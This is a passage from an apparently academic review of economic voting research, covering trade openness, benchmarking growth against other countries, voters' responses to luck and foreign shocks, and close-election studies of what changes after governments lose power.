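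The Netherlands shows how these explanations can overlap. In *Competency Signals and Rational Retrospective Economic Voting*, another chapter of their book, Duch and Stevenson report that opinions of the economy had a considerable effect on Dutch votes in 1985 and none ten years later. The country was already one of the world's most open economies in 1985, so openness can't easily explain the change. The government had gone from two parties to three, which may explain some of the change.

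### What voters believe about the government's control

Voters can discount the economy only because of constraints they know about. Hellwig and Samuels favour voters' perceptions as the explanation for their results. Chiozza and Manzetti report, however, that Hellwig and Samuels concede that election results and economic statistics cannot distinguish perceived constraints from real ones. Surveys can at least show what voters believe.

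Hellwig, in *Globalization and Mass Politics*, cites a 2008 survey in which more than half of Americans thought the federal government could manage the economy effectively, while 40 per cent thought ties to the global economy limited its ability to do so. That is a large minority for a country whose trade is small relative to its economy. Jack Vowles, whose work Park reviews, used surveys from 40 countries and found no relationship between globalization and voters' belief that it makes a difference who is in power. If people in open economies don't feel less able to change things by voting, it is less likely that they discount the economy. But the question is broad, and someone could think the choice of government matters a lot for schools or immigration but has very little effect on growth.

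Chiozza and Manzetti used a Pew Research Center survey of eight European countries from March and April 2012, during the euro crisis. They argue that voters who think economic trouble comes from abroad will judge leaders by where they seem to be taking the country. They found that people who were satisfied with their country's direction, or optimistic about its economy, tended to approve of how their leader had handled the crisis even if they thought the economy was currently in bad shape.

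This may not be evidence of discounting, because support for a leader can influence opinions of the country's direction just as it influences opinions of the economy. Also, two of the eight leaders, Lucas Papademos in Greece and Mario Monti in Italy, were unelected economists whom their parliaments had brought in to deal with the crisis. (The paper wrongly names Silvio Berlusconi as Italy's leader at the time.) Papademos didn't stand at the next election, so approval of him is weak evidence of how Greeks would vote.

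Their figures also show that about 84 per cent of Germans thought Angela Merkel had done at least a somewhat good job of dealing with the crisis, while no more than a third of Poles thought the same of Donald Tusk. This was despite Poland's economy growing by 2.8 per cent in 2009, when the average European economy shrank by more than 4 per cent. Tusk had still won re-election in October 2011, so approval on this question was a poor guide to votes as well as to growth.

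### Telling voters about foreign constraints

Experiments can test more directly whether beliefs about constraints change the economic vote, because researchers randomly assign what each respondent reads. *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions* (Kosmidis, 2018) reports one such experiment in Greece. Kosmidis varied how much freedom the government appeared to have and compared the strength of economic voting between groups. If voters discount as the formula implies, the economy should matter less to those who think the government has little freedom. Kosmidis found a strong economic vote, but its size did not vary significantly between groups.

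Greece may be a bad place for this experiment, even though foreign creditors had openly attached conditions to much of its economic policy. Greeks had been arguing about those conditions for years, so a few sentences in a questionnaire were unlikely to change what they believed. The experiment might produce a larger effect in a country where people had thought less about the matter.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. If the estimate for each group had a margin of error of 5 points, for example, the economic vote could fall from 10 points to 5 without the experiment detecting it. Park therefore overstates the result in writing that Kosmidis "proves" that limited room to manoeuvre does not weaken the role of the economy.

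### Results that contradict the prediction

Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck found a stable economic vote in seven European countries, using data that go back to 1950. Trade grew enormously in that time, so their finding is a serious problem for anyone who expects openness to have a large effect. According to Park, growth had about the same effect on votes whatever the level of trade.

Marco Giuliani's *Economic vote and globalization before and during the Great Recession* covers 168 elections in 38 democracies from 2000 to 2015. He found that the crisis changed, and even reversed, the effect of globalization on the economic vote. According to Park's summary, unemployment lost governments more votes in more integrated countries. Giuliani also separates economic openness from political globalization, which is sensible because joining an international organization can restrict a government's policies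 without changing how much the country trades.

The reversal is hard to explain with the simple formula. A worldwide financial crisis is an unusually obvious exogenous shock, so voters should have given economic results less weight than usual, particularly in open economies. The crisis may also have revealed more about competence, because governments responded to it so differently. If the variances of competence and exogenous shocks both rise from 1 to 3, the weight remains 0.5, and if competence variance rises more, the weight goes up. Another possibility is that the crisis did exceptional damage in some very open economies, such as Ireland and the Baltic states. If voters punish a disaster more than proportionally, the extra punishment could appear in a regression as an effect of openness.

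The theory doesn't clearly predict a weaker economic vote. Kenneth Scheve, whose work Park cites, found that integration with other markets can reduce exogenous variance, because a country that sells to many others depends less on any one of them. If exogenous variance fell from 1 to 0.5, the weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. Trade as a percentage of GDP measures how much a country buys and sells abroad, but the formula requires the size of the resulting shocks. Two countries with the same trade figure could have very different weights if one exports hundreds of products and the other exports mostly copper.

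### Comparing the economy with a neighbour's

Benchmarking, which means judging a government by its country's results relative to other countries', could let voters discount some of the luck in those results. Suppose competence has a variance of 1 in each of two countries, and both suffer the same exogenous shocks, with a variance of 3. A voter who looks only at growth at home should give it a weight of 0.25. If the voter subtracts the neighbour's growth, the shocks cancel out and leave the difference between the two governments' competence, which has a variance of 2 and gets a weight of 0.5. In this example, growth at home would get the same weight without benchmarking if the shocks had a variance of 1 instead of 3.

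Park argues that openness encourages such comparisons because trade brings more news about other countries and exposes similar countries to the same shocks. His formal version mistakenly subtracts one country's exogenous variance from the other's, which would give zero for any two equally volatile countries, even if their shocks were unrelated. The argument works if the formula instead measures how far the two countries' shocks occur together.

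To test it, Park used 156 elections in 29 countries since the 1980s. For each election he took as the benchmark the foreign country whose economy the domestic media mentioned most. His equation, without the control variables, is

vote share = a + bG + cB + dT + eGT + fBT

where G is domestic growth, B is growth in the benchmark country and T is trade as a percentage of GDP. If openness strengthens benchmarking, e should be positive and f negative, and they were. These are the estimated effects on the vote for the chief executive's party:

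| Trade as a share of GDP | 3 points more growth at home only | 3 points more growth in the benchmark country only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Gain of 2.2 points | Loss of 2.6 points |
| 150 per cent | Gain of 3.7 points | Loss of 3.9 points |

When trade was below about half of GDP, neither effect was statistically significant.

The estimates also imply that growth common to both countries has almost no effect, as it would if voters correctly ignored world booms. If both economies grow by an extra 3 points, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, leaving the party with a predicted loss of about 0.2 points at the higher level of trade and 0.5 at the lower.

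Several of Park's other results are less encouraging. He found no such pattern for unemployment, and capital flows mostly made no difference. The pattern also disappeared when he replaced the single benchmark with a weighted average of several countries. He suggests, plausibly, that voters find a single comparison easier, but a voter trying to identify competence would learn more from several neighbours. With three of them in the example above, the weight would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. Voters who compare with only one country are using a convenient rule of thumb, and some of what they credit to their own government will be due to the neighbour's incompetence.

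Park's model allows for permanent differences between countries, so much of the evidence comes from trade rising within each country since the 1980s. Over the same period, foreign news became easier to find and many voters became less loyal to parties. Either change could have strengthened voters' response to relative growth, even if trade had no effect.

Park's main example is the Czech Republic, where it does not work. Czech output fell by 4.5 per cent in 2009, close to the European average, but the Czech media mentioned Poland more than any other country. The Civic Democrats' vote then fell from 35.3 to 20.2 per cent at the 2010 election. Park contrasts this with 1998, when the country traded much less. He says the party lost few votes that year and stayed in office, even though the economy had grown more slowly than its benchmark.

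A party-funding scandal brought down the Civic Democrats' government in late 1997, and the Social Democrats took power after the 1998 election. By the 2010 election, a caretaker government had been in office for a year, and the Civic Democrats regained the premiership despite their losses. The growth gap was also more than twice as large in 2009 as in 1997, so a heavier loss would have been unsurprising even if trade had stayed the same.

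### How the conflicting results could fit together

Park's results need not contradict those of Hellwig and Samuels, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose voters respond only to the gap between growth at home and growth in a neighbouring country. In a fairly closed economy, each point of the gap adds 0.8 points to the incumbent's vote, and the gap and the growth shared with the neighbour each have a variance of 1. In an open economy, each point adds 1.2 points, but the variance of shared growth is 3.

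A researcher who leaves out the neighbour's growth will relate votes to total growth alone. If the gap and shared growth are unrelated, the estimate will be 0.8 × 1/(1 + 1), or 0.4, for the closed economy and 1.2 × 1/(1 + 3), or 0.3, for the open one. Economic voting therefore appears weaker in the open economy, even though voters there respond 50% more strongly to the gap. If each point of the gap were worth 1.6 points of the vote in the open economy, the estimate would be 0.4 in both, which would look like the stability that Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck found.

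This explanation is possible but not established. It requires shared growth to vary more in open economies, but Park's data show only that gaps in growth do not shrink as trade rises. The best test would estimate both equations on the same elections and use the measured size of foreign shocks instead of the amount of trade. It would also treat the Great Recession separately, given Giuliani's results, and account for coalitions and welfare spending.

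Until someone does this, the evidence that economic voting generally declines as economies open up is fairly weak. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that voters give less weight to growth their country shares with others. A researcher who finds a small economic vote in an open economy should add growth in a comparable country to the regression before concluding that voters there don't hold the government responsible.

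### When voters are right to respond less

The reasoning that can justify a weaker response to a coalition's record also applies to world markets. Suppose a voter prefers the governing party's other policies by the equivalent of 0.4 points of competence, and growth is 1 point lower than expected. With a weight of 0.5, the voter lowers their estimate of the government's competence by 0.5 and switches to the opposition, but with a weight of 0.25, the estimate falls by only 0.25 and the voter stays. If the exogenous variance has risen to 3, staying is the right decision, and a voter still using the old weight of 0.5 would abandon a preferred party because of evidence that was mostly luck.

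A stable economic vote can therefore be a bad sign if world markets have come to determine more of a country's growth. Researchers need to test separately whether voters fail to adjust, because the size of the economic vote cannot show this without an estimate of how much the government controls.

Even when voters are right to discount results set by world markets, doing so weakens their influence over the government, as it does under coalitions. Suppose a reform would raise growth by 1 point but lose the government 3 points of the vote among people it hurts. If voters reward a point of growth with 5 points of the vote, the government gains 2 points overall. If they reward it with 2.5, the government loses half a point, and one that cares only about re-election will drop the reform, even though it would help the economy equally in both cases.

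Duch and Stevenson's model explains how voters respond to the economy but not how governments respond to voters. Hamilton adds the government's response and applies the extended model to rent extraction, meaning private gain from public office. In his model, officials who face re-election take less because voters treat high rents as a sign of incompetence. Rents should therefore be lower where elected officials and their subordinates have a larger share of power over policy. He reports that this share predicts differences in rent extraction among rich democracies, though he describes the results as exploratory.

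His measures include surveys of perceived corruption, prosecutions for bribery and the parking tickets that countries' diplomats got in New York. These may reflect officials' honesty, but they don't measure how hard a government tries to raise growth. To measure that effort, a researcher would have to compare the policies governments chose, because growth also depends on the exogenous shocks that voters are trying to discount.

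## Testing whether voters punish governments for bad luck

Researchers can test whether voters punish governments for bad luck by splitting a country's growth in a given year into a part shared with other countries and a part specific to that country. They usually take average growth abroad as the shared part and the difference between home growth and that average as the country's own part. If voters don't hold governments responsible for luck, only the country's own part should affect votes.

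### The same growth at home, different growth abroad

Imagine two governments that each face an election with home growth of 1 per cent. Growth abroad is 3 per cent in the first case and −1 per cent in the second. Voters who don't benchmark look only at the 1 per cent, so they treat both governments alike. Voters who benchmark see one economy that is 2 points behind its peers and another that is 2 points ahead. If each point of growth is worth one point of the vote, compared with a year of zero growth, the results are:

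| Home growth | Growth abroad | Voters who don't benchmark | Voters who benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Government gains 1 point | Government loses 2 points |
| 1% | −1% | Government gains 1 point | Government gains 2 points |

Some voters may benchmark while others don't. If half do, the government loses half a point in the first case and gains 1.5 points in the second.

Voters who benchmark their economy against another country's can still misjudge what their government caused. Hayes, Imai and Shelton (2014), in *Attribution Error in Economic Voting*, give the example of an American slowdown that hurts Brazil through trade but hardly affects Uruguay, which depends less on American customers. Uruguayans who compared themselves with Brazil would reward their government for a difference that neither government had produced.

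How much of the growth abroad voters should subtract from growth at home depends on how much of it passes through to the home economy. If half passes through, they should subtract half. With home growth of 1 per cent, that gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points when growth abroad is 3 per cent, and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points when it is −1 per cent. The electorate in which half the voters benchmark produces the same results, so it would judge correctly as a whole even though none of its members did.

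### Two equations for the same votes

The best-known evidence that voters benchmark comes from Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*. Without the control variables, their equation is

vote share = a + b(G − W) + cW

where G is growth at home and W is growth abroad. They found that growth relative to other countries had a strong effect on the incumbent's vote, and that the growth a country shared with others had much less. The effect of relative growth was up to twice as large as the effect of national growth in the usual equation. If they are right, earlier researchers underestimated the economic vote by mixing growth that voters count with growth that they mostly ignore.

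Few voters know how fast foreign economies are growing, so they may need someone else to compare growth at home with growth abroad. Kayser and Peress looked for such comparisons in economic news, but Hayes and colleagues point out that the study used data from only one country over a short period.

Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville objected that researchers had misread results of this kind. They prefer to enter home growth and growth abroad separately:

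vote share = a + βG + γW

Multiplying out the brackets in Kayser and Peress's equation gives

vote share = a + bG + (c − b)W

so β = b and γ = c − b. The two equations fit the data equally well and predict the same vote in every election. But the coefficient on growth abroad answers a different question in each. In Kayser and Peress's equation, c is the effect of an extra point of growth abroad when the gap between home and abroad stays the same, which means that home growth must rise by a point too. In the other equation, γ is the effect of an extra point abroad when home growth stays the same, so the country falls a point further behind.

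If voters ignore other countries, γ is zero and c equals b. If they judge only by comparing their country with others, c is zero and γ equals −b. Evidence of benchmarking therefore requires c to be smaller than b. A statistically insignificant c isn't enough.

A significant effect of relative growth and an insignificant effect of shared growth aren't enough to show benchmarking. In an invented example, b, the effect of relative growth, is 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.4, and c, the effect of shared growth, is 0.5 with a margin of error of 0.7. Only b is significant, but γ is −0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.8 if the two estimates are independent. Growth abroad might therefore have no effect once home growth is taken into account. Comparing significance levels between countries with high and low clarity of responsibility involves the same mistake.

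When Arel-Bundock and his colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in this way, they found little evidence of benchmarking. Kayser and Peress defended their conclusion in a reply that used updated data. The algebraic point seems unanswerable to me, but it is about what counts as evidence, and a wide margin of error around γ doesn't show that voters ignore other countries. The data in the invented example are also compatible with voters who care only about the comparison.

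The correct standard for judging voters lies between these extremes and depends on p, the share of growth abroad that passes through to the home economy. Voters who attribute growth correctly will respond to G − pW, so γ equals −pb and c equals (1 − p)b. In a country that foreign markets hardly affect, p is near zero, and voters are right to ignore growth abroad. A positive c is evidence that voters reward luck only if it is larger than (1 − p)b, so a researcher needs an estimate of p as well as voting data.

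The result also depends on which foreign countries go into W. Park found that growth shared with a benchmark country has almost no effect on votes, but this result disappeared when he averaged several countries. Becher, Brouard and Stegmueller (2024), in *Endogenous Benchmarking and Government Accountability*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how citizens choose their comparisons. In experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic, they studied both the benchmarks people choose for themselves and exposure to a benchmark chosen by the researchers. If a government's supporters tend to pick countries that are doing worse, benchmarking could bring back the partisan bias that makes opinions of the economy hard to interpret.

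### Growth imported from trading partners

Hayes and colleagues studied changes of government in 72 democracies between 1990 and 2009. For each country, they added up growth in its export markets, weighting each market by the country's exports there as a share of its GDP. They estimated how much of the country's own growth this index predicted, then used the predicted part to explain whether the prime minister or president changed in an election year.

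The middle step puts imported growth on the same scale as home growth. If a one-point foreign slowdown lowers home growth by half a point and raises the chance of a new leader by 4 percentage points, each point of home growth lost this way raises that chance by 8 points. Only half of the slowdown reached the home economy, so someone who skipped this step and used the 4-point figure might wrongly conclude that voters had forgiven the other half.

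Hayes and colleagues found that each point of growth lost because of trading partners raised the chance of replacement by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with an overall rate of 58 per cent. Voters didn't seem to distinguish between imported and domestic growth. The design comes from research on company bosses by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that pay responded as much to profits from luck as to profits in general. Shareholders have far more reason than voters to study the accounts, so the voters' mistake looks less surprising.

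The analysis also removes anything that affected all the countries in the same year, so it compares countries whose customers were booming with countries whose customers were in trouble. A voter who benchmarked against the world average could still make this mistake, so the result doesn't contradict Kayser and Peress.

The effect was smaller in countries with freer media, more education or longer experience of democracy, and largely absent in a privileged group of these countries. These advantages tend to occur together, and often with generous unemployment benefits, so it is difficult to know which matters. The measure of turnover is also rough, because it mixes electoral defeats with departures caused by term limits and party revolts.

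Studies within federal countries avoid some of these differences. Justin Wolfers, whose work Hayes and colleagues review, found that governors of American oil-producing states were more likely to win re-election when oil prices were rising. Andrew Leigh and Mark McLeish found that Australian state governments benefited both from low unemployment relative to the rest of the country and from low unemployment nationwide. Australian voters therefore appear to reward state governments for both competence and luck.

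### Commodity prices and Latin American presidents

Luck is easiest to identify when nobody in the country could have caused it. Ecuador doesn't determine the price of oil, for example, and Latin American presidents don't set American interest rates. In *Presidential success and the world economy* (2016), Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco combined commodity prices and international interest rates into an index of good economic times. They expected the index to matter most in countries that save little and export commodities, because these countries need foreign capital and sell goods at world prices. Ten of the region's 18 countries fit this description.

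Campello and Zucco carried out three tests. The index predicted both economic performance and presidents' success in elections in the ten countries, but neither in the others. It also predicted the president's popularity in Brazil, which is one of the ten, but not in Mexico, which isn't. They concluded that many voters in the ten countries do not separate luck from competence.

Campello and Zucco offer some historical support for this in *Representation in Volatile Economies*, the introduction to their later book. Presidents' popularity soared in the 2000s, when commodity prices were high and interest rates low. The boom helped both Álvaro Uribe, on the right in Colombia, and Hugo Chávez, on the left in Venezuela. Their policies had little in common, so the boom is a more likely explanation for their popularity than any policy.

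Their opening example is less convincing. Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela during the oil boom of the 1970s and left office popular. He returned in 1989, when oil was much cheaper, and had to leave before the end of his term. But the first mass protests followed an austerity programme that he had introduced himself, and he lost office over charges of misusing public money. Cheap oil made his second term harder, but it doesn't fully explain his removal.

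The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of elections, because the index is the same for every country in a given year. Ten presidents who did well in the same boom are closer to one observation than to ten. Other changes across the region at about that time, such as the end of high inflation, could account for some of the pattern.

Carlin and Hellwig (2019), in *The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success*, challenge the study on other grounds. Campello and Zucco classified countries by their average commodity exports and debt payments from 1980 to 2012, so Brazil is always in the exposed group and Mexico never is. Yet Brazil's debt payments varied a great deal over those years, as did Mexico's debt payments and commodity exports. Campello and Zucco also tried to measure presidents' merit as the growth that their index could not explain, and found that it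 didn't affect re-election. Carlin and Hellwig object that this growth also reflects many things besides merit, such as court decisions, local business investment and policies that international lenders imposed.

Carlin and Hellwig propose that voters consider how much of the economy the president has chosen to control. Presidents who intervene heavily in markets accept responsibility for the results, while those who leave more to markets signal that they have little control over them. When Carlin and Hellwig replaced the fixed classification with a measure of economic policy that changes over time, they found that voters throughout the region held interventionist presidents more responsible.

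This is good evidence that Latin American voters don't respond mechanically to world prices, but weaker evidence that they ignore luck. A president who nationalizes the oil industry still doesn't control the price of oil, so voters who give that president more credit for a boom may just be rewarding a different kind of president for luck. But a government that owns the oil company decides how to use the windfall, so voters can learn more about it from a boom than they could about a government that had sold the company.

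Giving voters better information may not help much. In survey experiments, Campello and Zucco found that telling people about international conditions changed only the opinions of politically sophisticated respondents, and only slightly. They are more hopeful about fiscal rules that make governments save in booms and spend in slumps, because voters who feel these swings less have less luck to mistake for government performance. They admit that this is still unproven.

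### European governments after Lehman Brothers

Bad luck can also make a government more popular. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad* (Ciobanu and van Spanje, 2025) compares people interviewed before that date with people interviewed afterwards. Nobody could have timed an interview to follow the bankruptcy, so the two groups should have been similar in other respects, and they were similar on the characteristics the survey recorded.

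On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction with the national economy fell by about half a point, while satisfaction with the national government rose by between 0.14 and 0.25. The rise took about two weeks to become statistically significant and had reached 0.29 after 60 days. It was larger among people who hadn't voted for the government. In a separate survey covering all 27 countries then in the EU, trust in governments rose by 2 points as opinions of the economy worsened. American voters also became gloomier about their economy but did not become more favourable to the incumbents.

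Europeans seem to have rallied behind their leaders, as people often do after a terrorist attack. Their satisfaction with their government would have fallen if they had simply blamed it for bad times, and wouldn't have changed if they had completely discounted a foreign shock. Ciobanu and van Spanje also found no sign that opposition parties had become more critical in parliament.

Taken country by country, the increase was statistically significant only in Britain and the Netherlands. It was smaller and uncertain in Spain and Norway, and there was no rally in Germany or Switzerland, where the governments included most of the large parties. The study also can't separate the effect of the bankruptcy from the effect of the bank rescues that followed. European governments were rescuing banks within weeks, and voters may have been giving them credit for that.

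The goodwill also did not last. In the 2010 elections, Labour's vote share fell by about 6 points and it lost office in Britain, while the Dutch prime minister's Christian Democrats lost nearly half their vote. Other events since the crash, including austerity and the collapse of the Dutch coalition, may have affected these results. But a survey taken two months after a crash is a poor predictor of how voters will treat the government once unemployment has risen.

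### Whether responding to luck is irrational

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels interpret findings like those of Hayes and colleagues as blind retrospection, meaning that voters punish governments for hard times without working out who caused them. In their most famous case, sharks killed several people off the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916, and Achen and Bartels estimate that Woodrow Wilson lost votes in the beach towns that November. Other researchers dispute the estimate. But if voters do behave this way, it is hard to see how they could use elections to choose competent governments.

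Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, show that when incumbents lose votes after a hurricane, the election results alone don't prove that voters are punishing them for bad luck. Politicians don't cause hurricanes, but they influence how well a place has prepared for one, so a hurricane reveals something about the incumbent that voters would not otherwise have known.

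In a numerical version of their example, 60 per cent of incumbents and 50 per cent of challengers are good at the job. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing new and re-elect every incumbent, because incumbents are more likely to be good. After a hurricane, voters can see who had prepared, so they keep the good 60 per cent and dismiss the rest. A researcher would find that hurricanes reduce the re-election rate from 100 to 60 per cent, even though no voter has blamed anyone for the weather. The information also benefits voters, raising the chance that the next officeholder is good from 60 to 80 per cent, because half the replacements are good too.

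The prediction that luck shouldn't affect votes comes from models that add luck to competence, as Duch and Stevenson's does. In such a model, voters who can see how bad the disaster was simply lower the standard they expect by the same amount, and the incumbent's chances don't change. Ashworth and colleagues replace the sum with

result = (q − d)^k + noise

where q is the incumbent's quality and d is the severity of the disaster. If k is 1, this is the additive model again. With any other value, a disaster changes how far apart the results of good and bad governments are. Here is the gap for governments of quality 1.5 and 1, the values in their example:

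| k | Gap with no disaster | Gap when d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Voters learn more about their government when a disaster widens the gap in results between good and bad governments, as a hurricane does when some governments have prepared better than others. They learn less when a disaster narrows that gap. For example, a government that is good at attracting investment may look no better than a bad one in a year when a disaster has stopped all investment.

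A better test of whether voters are learning from disasters is to compare incumbents they already thought better than the challenger with incumbents they thought worse. More information can cost the first group support and win support for the second. So a disaster that makes good and bad governments easier to tell apart should hurt the first group and help the second, and one that makes them harder to tell apart should do the opposite. If the same kind of disaster hurts both groups, learning is a poor explanation. Researchers would need to know what voters thought of the government beforehand, perhaps from earlier polls. Few of the studies that claim to find irrational voters have tried this.

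Learning by voters may plausibly explain some of the evidence from trade and commodities. When the price of copper falls, voters can learn whether the government saved anything while copper was expensive, and when a banking crisis starts abroad, they can learn how well it had regulated banks at home. Hayes and colleagues found smaller effects in countries with educated voters and free media, but this doesn't settle whether voters are learning, because those who already know a lot about their government have less to learn from a crisis. It is hard to imagine, though, what voters could have learned about Wilson from shark attacks.

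Irrational voters needn't be bad for democracy. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita 2014) argues that researchers can't judge how well a democracy performs from voters' competence alone, because politicians adjust to the voters they face. The main problem with Ferejohn's model, for example, is that forward-looking voters can't credibly threaten to dismiss a lazy incumbent. Voters who angrily throw out any government after a bad term make that threat credible.

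### What punishment for luck does to the measures

Campello and Zucco argue that votes cast on results outside the government's control give it no good incentives. This is slightly overstated if the government has some influence over growth. Voters who ignore the causes of growth will still reward the government for an extra point of growth that it produced. But the votes it gains are less likely to decide the election, because luck changes so many others.

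Take a government that is level with the opposition before the economy has any effect. Each point of growth that voters count adds 2 points to its lead. Governments' own contributions to growth vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck from abroad, all of which passes through to home growth, varies with a standard deviation of 3. Everything else that affects the lead has a standard deviation of 4 points. The table compares voters who correctly remove the luck with voters who respond to all growth alike:

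| | Voters remove luck | Voters count all growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of defeat | 50% | 50% |
| Economic vote estimated from home growth alone | 0.2 points per point of growth | 2 points per point of growth |
| Chance of re-election if the government adds nothing to growth | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of re-election if it adds 1 point | 69% | 61% |

The turnover rate is the same in both columns. The economic vote is ten times larger where voters count all growth, because most changes in growth are luck, which the other electorate ignores. But adding a point of growth raises a government's chances of re-election by 11 percentage points when voters count all growth and by 19 when they ignore luck. Using the economic vote to measure accountability would therefore rank the two electorates in the wrong order.

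Punishment for luck can also strengthen the incentive to raise growth. If the government starts 10 points ahead, adding a point of growth raises its chance of re-election by about half a percentage point where voters filter out luck and by 3.5 points where they don't. If it adds nothing to growth, its chance of defeat rises from less than 1 per cent to 8 per cent when voters punish it for bad luck, which gives it a reason to build a larger lead. Punishment for luck therefore weakens incentives most in close elections, where voters would otherwise have the most influence.

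Adding growth abroad to the regression would distinguish the two electorates. In this example, Kayser and Peress's b is 2 for both, since both reward a government that does better than the rest of the world. Their c is zero where voters remove luck and 2 where they don't. This is harder with real data, because researchers have to estimate how much foreign growth passes through to the domestic economy and allow for what voters might reasonably learn from a crisis.

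## Checking whether a change of government changes policy and results

Turnover rates and the economic vote show what voters do to governments, but not whether the next government acts differently or gets better results. Voters could remove three governments in a row over high unemployment and end up with the same budget and unemployment rate. To check for this, researchers have to track policy and living conditions after the election.

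Comparing countries that changed government with countries that didn't can mislead, because voters tend to dismiss governments in bad years, and better years usually follow, whoever is in power. If growth is zero before an election and then returns to a normal 2 per cent, the new government may have done nothing to cause it. Likewise, a government re-elected when growth is 4 per cent will seem to have made things worse once growth falls back to 2 per cent.

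### Comparing narrow defeats with narrow victories

A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by using close elections. If an incumbent loses by half a percentage point, a late scandal or bad weather could have changed the result. Countries where the incumbent narrowly lost should therefore be similar, on average, to countries where it narrowly won. If the two groups later diverge, the election result is probably the reason.

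Very few elections are that close, so researchers include others and fit a line on each side of the dividing point:

improvement = a + bX + cXT + gT + error

X is the challenger's lead, which is negative if the incumbent wins, and T is 1 if the incumbent loses and 0 otherwise. At X = 0 the two lines differ by g, the estimated effect of a defeat.

In a made-up example, an outcome does not improve where the incumbent won by 10 points and improves by 0.1 where it won by 5, so a line through these results reaches 0.2 at a margin of zero. The outcome improves by 0.4 where the incumbent lost by 10 points and by 0.45 where it lost by 5, so the line for losses reaches 0.5 at zero. The estimated effect of defeat is the gap between the two lines at that point, 0.3. Subtracting the average improvement where the incumbent won from the average where it lost would give 0.375.

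The design fails if governments can rig close elections, because the narrow winners would then include the most unscrupulous incumbents. If incumbents win many more close elections than they lose, that is a warning sign of rigging.

### The effects of turnover since 1946

Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, applied this design to 671 presidential and 1,817 parliamentary elections in 201 countries between 1946 and 2018. They measured the change in each outcome as its average over the four years after the election minus its value in the year before. Their main estimate uses about 860 elections with margins of up to 14.4 points.

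They found no sign of rigging in the sample as a whole. They did find a sign of it among elections that experts had judged not free and fair, but experts may be more likely to call an election unfair because the incumbent won. The main results held without those elections.

These are the estimated effects of an incumbent's defeat, in standard deviations, with positive numbers for improvements:

| Outcome | Effect | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
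|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per head | 0.04 | No |
| Inflation | 0.43 | Yes |
| Unemployment | 0.22 | No |
| Trade as a share of GDP | 0.25 | Yes |
| Index of these four | 0.27 | Yes |
| Human development (income, health and education) | 0.20 | No |
| Quality of democracy | 0.19 | Yes |
| General index | 0.28 | Yes |

For a single outcome that follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.28 standard deviations would move a country from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, which is a large effect for one election. The effect grows gradually until about the third year.

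Growth, the figure that researchers most often use to estimate the economic vote, hardly changed. The close-election estimate is −0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. A useful effect is therefore possible, but there is no good evidence here that voters who dismiss a government over slow growth get faster growth. In a simple comparison, growth improved by 0.13 standard deviations more after a change of executive than after other elections. Slumps that end by themselves could explain why this figure is higher than the close-election estimate.

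Counting more trade as better performance is also debatable, because a government that opens its economy may leave its successors with less freedom to set policy. The estimated effect depends on the data source, falling from 0.25 with World Bank data to 0.06 with data from CEPII, a French research centre.

Losing first place in a parliamentary election that chooses a government raised the probability of a change in the executive by only 38 percentage points, because the largest party may not govern. Marx and colleagues estimated that an actual change in the executive improved the general index by 0.34.

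### Why performance might improve

New governments could do better because they change policy. Marx and colleagues measured the size of changes in public spending, tax revenue and debt, regardless of direction. If direction counted, a new left-wing government that raised spending by 2 per cent of GDP and a new right-wing one that cut it by 2 per cent would average out to zero change, even though both had changed policy. Marx and colleagues found 0.21 standard deviations more policy change after an incumbent's defeat, but this was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

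The benefits were also greatest where there was an obvious problem to fix. A defeat lowered inflation by 0.92 standard deviations where it had been above the median, but had almost no effect where it had been low. Unemployment fell by 0.71 standard deviations where it had been above the median and by 0.04 where it had been low.

The other explanation is that a new leader has an incentive to build a reputation, whereas voters have already made up their minds about one who has governed for years. Perceived corruption fell by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations after turnovers, depending on the measure, and the effect grew during the term. But most of this evidence comes from experts' perceptions. The effect on recorded corruption incidents was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

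Governments that narrowly win re-election may also be unusually bad, because they might expect to lose next time and stop trying. That would make challengers who won look good by comparison. When Marx and colleagues extended the estimate to elections that the challenger won by up to 10 points, the effect on the general index fell to between 0.16 and 0.18. The benefit therefore probably isn't confined to very close elections, but the main estimate may be too high for an ordinary election.

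Individual cases are much harder to interpret. The paper credits Germany's 2005 turnover, which made Angela Merkel chancellor, with social reforms and better economic performance. But her predecessor's most important labour-market reform had taken effect that January, and his party stayed in government as her coalition partner. The fall in unemployment after 2005 could therefore be a delayed result of the previous government's policy.

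### What the average leaves out

Voters could have influence even if the effect were zero. Two parties that both fear defeat might adopt the same popular policies, so it would make no difference which one won. A positive effect shows that it matters who governs, but the new government may still not do what voters wanted.

The estimate is an average over 72 years, so a large change in the past few years could easily go unnoticed. This is the most serious limit for anyone studying a recent loss of influence. If the true effect were 0.31 in nine tenths of the elections and zero in the most recent tenth, the average would still be 0.28. Analysing the most recent tenth separately wouldn't help much, because the margin of error would grow from about 0.2 to about 0.65. The data also stop in 2018.

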